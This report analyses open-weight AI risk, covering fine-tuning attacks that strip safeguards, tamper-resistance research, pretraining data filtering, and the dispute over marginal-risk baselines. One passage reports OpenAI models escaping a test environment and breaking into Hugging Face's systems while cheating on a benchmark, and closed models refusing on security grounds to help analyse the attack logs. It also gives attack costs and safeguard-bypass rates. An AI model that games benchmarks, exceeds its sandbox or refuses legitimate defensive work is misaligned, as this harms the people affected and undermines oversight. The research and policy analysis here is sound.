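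Openness makes outside testing easier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that anyone can scrutinise an open system, while only the company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model was only months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and refused none of the risky ones. The finding is useful, but SaferAI could publish it only after the release, when nobody could withdraw the weights.

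### Testing fewer models

Perhaps most modified models don't need a test. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the burden depends on the threshold of capability or computation above which testing applies. European law already uses such a threshold. Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required evaluations from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A threshold of this kind would exempt much of what people download. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that models with under one billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads where the size is known, and models with over 100 billion for about 1 percent.

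But the exempt models are not the ones at issue. A fine-tuned version of a very capable model inherits its capabilities while using very little additional computation, so a threshold that counts only that computation would miss it. A threshold based on capability would cover it, but someone would have to test the model to learn whether it exceeded the threshold.

A better answer is for the original developer to build the most dangerous version it can and test that before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that version is tolerable, the weaker versions other people make need no separate test for the same danger, so one good test can cover thousands of modified models without anyone having to identify their builders. The calculation with 400 models is then much less persuasive.

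However, the developer can test only what it thinks of and can afford at the time, and someone may later find better data or a better technique. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argues that improvements after pretraining make current test results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have studied fine-tuning much more than other ways of altering a model, and that no standard test covers the full range. A worst-case test for misuse also reveals little about misalignment. It can show that a model is too weak to help build a weapon, but not that a version a company has adapted for its own staff will behave as intended.

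Hosting sites could screen for dangerous models, since most people get their models from a few places. These sites already have content policies, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that violate them. Software can infer from the weights whether one model descends from another, so a site could flag the descendants of a model known to be dangerous. But current methods compare models in pairs, and the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* alone would make about 37 million pairs. The methods also have trouble with models merged from several parents, and merging is one of the forms of cost sharing that worried Chan and colleagues. Sites also can't check models that are never uploaded to them.

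### Self-destructing models and unlearning

Chan and colleagues also considered a different approach, in which developers release models that resist harmful changes. Safeguards of the time were easy to remove, and they called for research into ones that would survive fine-tuning. Their main example came from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who wanted fine-tuning for a chosen harmful task to be as hard as training a new model from scratch. An attacker would then gain nothing by downloading the weights. They defined the attacker's gain as

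E = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here θ stands for the released weights, θʳ for random ones, and Dₙ for n examples of the harmful task. The attacker tries various fine-tuning procedures f, and M is the resulting model's score. E is the best score the attacker can reach from the released model minus the best score from random weights. The developer wants E to be zero or less for the harmful task and the model to stay useful for everything else.

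The developer trains the model with two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for the harmful task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attacker does worse, and also trains the model on a task it should keep doing well. After many rounds, the harmful task should be hard to learn from the resulting weights.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify each person's profession but not their gender. Identifying gender stood in for a harmful use. After 50,000 training steps, the protected model was no better a starting point for learning gender than random weights, but it still identified professions well. An older method, which removes information without simulating later fine-tuning, gave no protection.

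The result showed that the idea could work on one pair of tasks. The developer must know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues measured how much data an attacker would need but left the question of how much computing power for later. They had not yet tested the method against adapters, a family of fine-tuning techniques that need little computing power and are closely related to LoRA.

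Machine unlearning, the other approach that Chan and colleagues named, aims to remove particular knowledge from a model after training. Their example was information about chemical synthesis, but they described removing it from the training data, a different method that has turned out to matter more.

Neither approach has yet produced a dependable safeguard for large models. Developers of new defences often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test these defences, the best hold for around several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A likely reason the defences fail is that training applied at the end suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back.

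### Filtering the pretraining data

A model cannot recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models and first removed documents related to dangerous biology for the others.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and kept the roughly 91 percent that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model, trained on documents that experts had labelled, then classified the rest, and the filter kept those classified as harmless. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, over 8 percent of the total. Even with the second stage, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

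O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Each question had four options, but always picking the longest one scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their scores on general tests did not drop.

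Then the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not fill the gap in the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the added safeguards. That may be the more useful result for a well-meaning builder who only wants to adapt a model. Every model built from a filtered one starts with the same gap, whether or not anyone tests it.

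Requiring 10,000 steps adds little to the cost of an attack. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $136 at the $3.99 an hour that Together AI charged for a GpU with somewhat less memory. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the cost of data. The WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make, and text that was actually dangerous would presumably be harder to assemble. If they are right, an attacker has to find the knowledge that filtering removed and teach it to the model, which restores the obstacle that Chan and colleagues were least sure about. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it remains unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker.

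Filtering gives much less protection when the model receives the missing information during use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, an added safeguard, stopped this by disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences held when the team combined different kinds of attack. The team noted that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. A layperson might need help to understand it, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether a filtered model with a search tool does as well on complex tasks as an unfiltered one.

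The experiment also used small models with modest abilities, and the results may not carry over to large ones. According to Casper and colleagues, one form of filtering that OpenAI tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, so it is unlikely to do much about misalignment. The value of filtering is an open question in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

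Developers had adopted little of this by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) covered eight leading companies and recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven that had released the weights of at least one model. The eighth, Anthropic, had released no weights. Casper and colleagues examined documentation for ten model families. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of those passages concerned later stages of training. None of the documentation mentioned training against tampering.

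Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using such methods, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The last explanation fits unlearning well but filtering less well, because filtering is inexpensive and at least one strong result supports it. But developers have to apply filtering before pretraining, so it can't protect weights that people have already downloaded.

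## The marginal-risk objection and the dispute over the baseline

The main objection to the hazard argument is also based on the weights that people have already downloaded. If dangerous help is already available, a new open-weight model may add little to it. Kapoor and colleagues call what the model adds "marginal risk", meaning the extra risk of intentional misuse that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point.

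They set out six steps for assessing it. Spear phishing, the sending of scam emails tailored to their recipients, makes a convenient example:

1. Identify the threat. Analysts should say how someone would carry out the scam, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning the harm such scams do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws, and how well they work.
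4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter stops scam emails whether a person or a model wrote them, an open model that writes them adds little.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as forecasts of how capable or cheap models will become.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored one study for each of seven kinds of misuse against these steps. All were incomplete except the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The study of biological weapons, for example, did not compare the model's help with what anyone could find on the internet. They stressed that a study with such gaps may still be right, but does not establish an increased risk on its own. They had also picked studies that discussed openness, whether or not those studies set out to compare open models with anything. The scores are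 therefore a better guide to the state of the evidence in early 2024 than to the quality of each study.

### Software flaws and sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. In the first, attackers use models to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders use the same tools, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models.

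Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much. Both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 found a known flaw in a piece of code they were given. A company that monitors its users would struggle to tell an attacker looking for such flaws from a programmer checking their own work. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

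Open-weight models have become far better at this work since 2024. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched leading US models in two security evaluations. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

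Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build a complete working attack without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though it could also help defenders. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders.

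There is much less evidence of actual harm. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used. The verdict of "low" was reasonable in 2024, but upholding it now would require a new argument about defence, because attackers can download the capability.

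noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, quotes Z.ai as saying that the GLM-5.3 model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from training after pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI had found that extra hacking practice did little for gpt-oss, but Z.ai's result suggests that such training can add a dangerous capability when the starting model is strong enough, although a small group might not be able to afford it.

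Kapoor and colleagues' second case was sexual images of real people, made without their consent. These existed long before foundation models. People made them with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 with simpler machine learning. But open image models made them easier to produce. Someone could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person and share it, and others could then use it without expertise. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

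Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable, citing several incidents that had clearly harmed people. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of the underlying models and recommended acting against the specially adapted versions and the distribution of the images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, downloaded almost 15 million times in total.

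In this case, fine-tuning creates most of the added risk because it turns a general image model into a tool aimed at one person. The marginal-risk method therefore supports the hazard argument in a field that Chan and colleagues did not discuss.

### The six steps applied to the 2023 paper

Kapoor and colleagues neither cited nor scored the paper by Chan and colleagues. They did score the 2023 report by Seger and colleagues, which Chan and Bucknall co-wrote, on its treatment of cyberattacks. The table's middle column lists their reasons. For comparison, the right-hand column shows this report's own application of the same steps to Chan and colleagues' misuse argument, which Kapoor and colleagues might judge differently.

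| Step | Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks, as judged by Kapoor and colleagues | Chan and colleagues on misuse (editorial reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Creation of malware, in very broad terms, with no clear attackers | Clear: small non-state groups, with chemical weapons as the example |
| Existing risk | No account of how common or harmful such attacks are | Assumes that motivated groups exist but does not estimate how often they attack |
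| Existing defences | Some examples, such as payments for reporting flaws, but no analysis in depth | Partial: discusses deterrence by states, but says little about other protection |
| Evidence of marginal risk | None, and no comparison with the internet or closed models | An argument but no measurements; concedes that models of the time did not seem helpful |
| Ease of new defence | Brief, without an estimate of how much defences would help | Partial: proposes safeguards and research, most of them unproven |
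| Uncertainty | Does not analyse the balance of attack and defence in cybersecurity | Clear: names training data, future models and the balance of attack and defence |

The paper by Chan and colleagues would thus have been grouped with the six incomplete studies, mainly because it lacked evidence at the fourth step. It could hardly have supplied that evidence in 2023, since it was about the next generation of models.

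The two papers also use different baselines. Chan and colleagues compared expensive fine-tuning with cheap fine-tuning, holding the supply of downloadable models fixed, while Kapoor and colleagues compared a world with open models to one without them. An open model might add little to what web search offers today, even as cheaper fine-tuning steadily increases what people can get out of the model.

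Both conclusions can be true of the same period. Chan and colleagues made a claim about hazard alone, and if hazard doubles while better defences halve vulnerability, risk stays the same. Evidence that risk stayed level therefore does not refute their claim, but they would need evidence about defences to show that risk has risen.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known kinds of risk, and a footnote sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over from humans. Because the framework is about intentional misuse, it does not cover Chan and colleagues' concern that someone acting in good faith might build or use an untested, misaligned model.

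### What to compare a new model with

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues left that choice open. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reports that developers do not consistently say which they use. It warns that with a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe even as the total danger becomes unacceptable.

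A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a developer refuses to release any model that is more than 10 percent riskier than the baseline, and each of ten successive models is 5 percent riskier than the one before. If the baseline is always the latest model, all ten pass. Yet the total has grown by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 0.63

or 63 percent. Measured against the starting point, the second model would already have failed, at 10.25 percent. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment commissioned by governments, gave a warning of this kind in January 2025, and people often call the problem the "boiling frog" effect.

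*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen companies that had published safety policies by October 2025 referred in them to comparisons with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

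Williams and colleagues thought marginal risk was a sensible measure in general but saw several problems with this use of it. A company already struggles to measure the dangerous capabilities of its own models, and it may know little about a rival's safeguards. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them even if it is no worse than the first. One company that lowers its standards could also lead many others to do the same at once. Williams and colleagues noted that other industries use marginal risk differently. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, but an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

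David Krueger, who wrote the 2023 hazard paper with three co-authors, rejected the idea more bluntly in *Marginal risk is BS*, an April 2026 post on the blog The Real AI. Krueger imagined a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic through poor security, and argued that finding another laboratory just as careless would not make this acceptable. Krueger also pointed out that a developer can make the marginal risk of each release as small as it likes by dividing the same progress into smaller, more frequent releases. In the calculation above, ten releases that together raised risk by 63 percent would each pass the 10 percent rule, although a single release with the same effect would fail.

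One of Krueger's arguments did not survive the comments. Krueger had reasoned that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter answered with an example about superintelligent AI that could kill everyone. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of building it, and whichever system comes first has a 10 percent chance of being safe. With two developers the risk of catastrophe is

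(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4 percent

and with three it is

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28 percent

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total. Krueger accepted that the original reasoning was too naive and added a footnote saying so.

The correction arguably makes the underlying complaint stronger. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that, given the other two, it adds only 2.88 points. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk the developers create together. When any one of several developers is enough to cause the harm, the marginal risk from each can be small however large the total is.

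There is still a good reason to use a post-AI baseline, despite Krueger's moral objection. Suppose an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards is already available for download. If 95 of every 100 would-be attackers would use that model instead, withholding the new one stops at most five, and everyone else loses the new model's benefits. Filtering training data is similarly limited in the short run, because attackers can switch to an unfiltered model of similar ability. Filtering becomes more valuable as new models surpass the old ones.

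This defence applies only to a model that has an equal, so it doesn't apply to a developer who is the first to publish a new capability or whose model is a little better than the rest. It also treats what other developers do as fixed, though an agreement among them might reduce the total danger. The post-AI baseline is right for a developer deciding on a single release, who needs to know what that release would change. But a government deciding whether the overall danger is tolerable needs a baseline that does not move each time someone releases a model.

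GLM-5.3 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Compared with Claude Mythos Preview, it added almost nothing to what AI could do. But attackers could not download Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 added much more to what they could get. An assessor who counted restricted models as "already available" would have missed most of that increase.

### Release decisions from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open models that considered their marginal risks and benefits. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

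The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that regulators should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks relative to earlier computer systems. Kapoor and colleagues had also wanted research to come before most new restrictions, but they found that existing studies could not settle the size of the risk in most cases. That finding does not show that the models are either safe or dangerous. The practical disagreement is over who should have to produce the evidence and what should happen in the meantime.

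The dispute sharpened in the summer of 2026, as the US government debated how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed prohibition and asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. They argued that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

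Both sides could cite an incident from that month. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so it used open models that it could run itself. Supporters of open weights could therefore argue that defenders need open models, even against attacks by a closed developer's models. Their critics could reply that the attack showed what models of that ability can do, and that nobody can recall such a model after its weights are published.

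Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply on the company's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. He made a kind of marginal-risk argument himself, saying that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate US businesses. But he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, so that evidence about the risk would be available before the decision.

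Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests in it. Nvidia, a leading supporter of the letter, sells chips and gains when people run more models. Many other signatories sell computing services or build products on models they can get for free. Anthropic earns its money from access to closed models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and competes with Z.ai, whose model it criticised in September. These interests do not settle who is right, and they don't predict every position, since Google and OpenAI also sell mainly closed models and both signed.

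Z.ai combined several of these ideas by giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and holding back the weights for safety checks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the checks did not produce strong safeguards, but the delay did give some defenders a short head start.

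In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI set out a fuller policy in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. They also warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. A developer following this policy would use both baselines, but the framework does not specify how large an accumulated increase should stop a release.

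Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, have since emphasised defence more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they described society's resilience as the most neglected protection against AI risks. Measures that strengthen it, such as fixing software faster, work against attackers whichever model they have downloaded.
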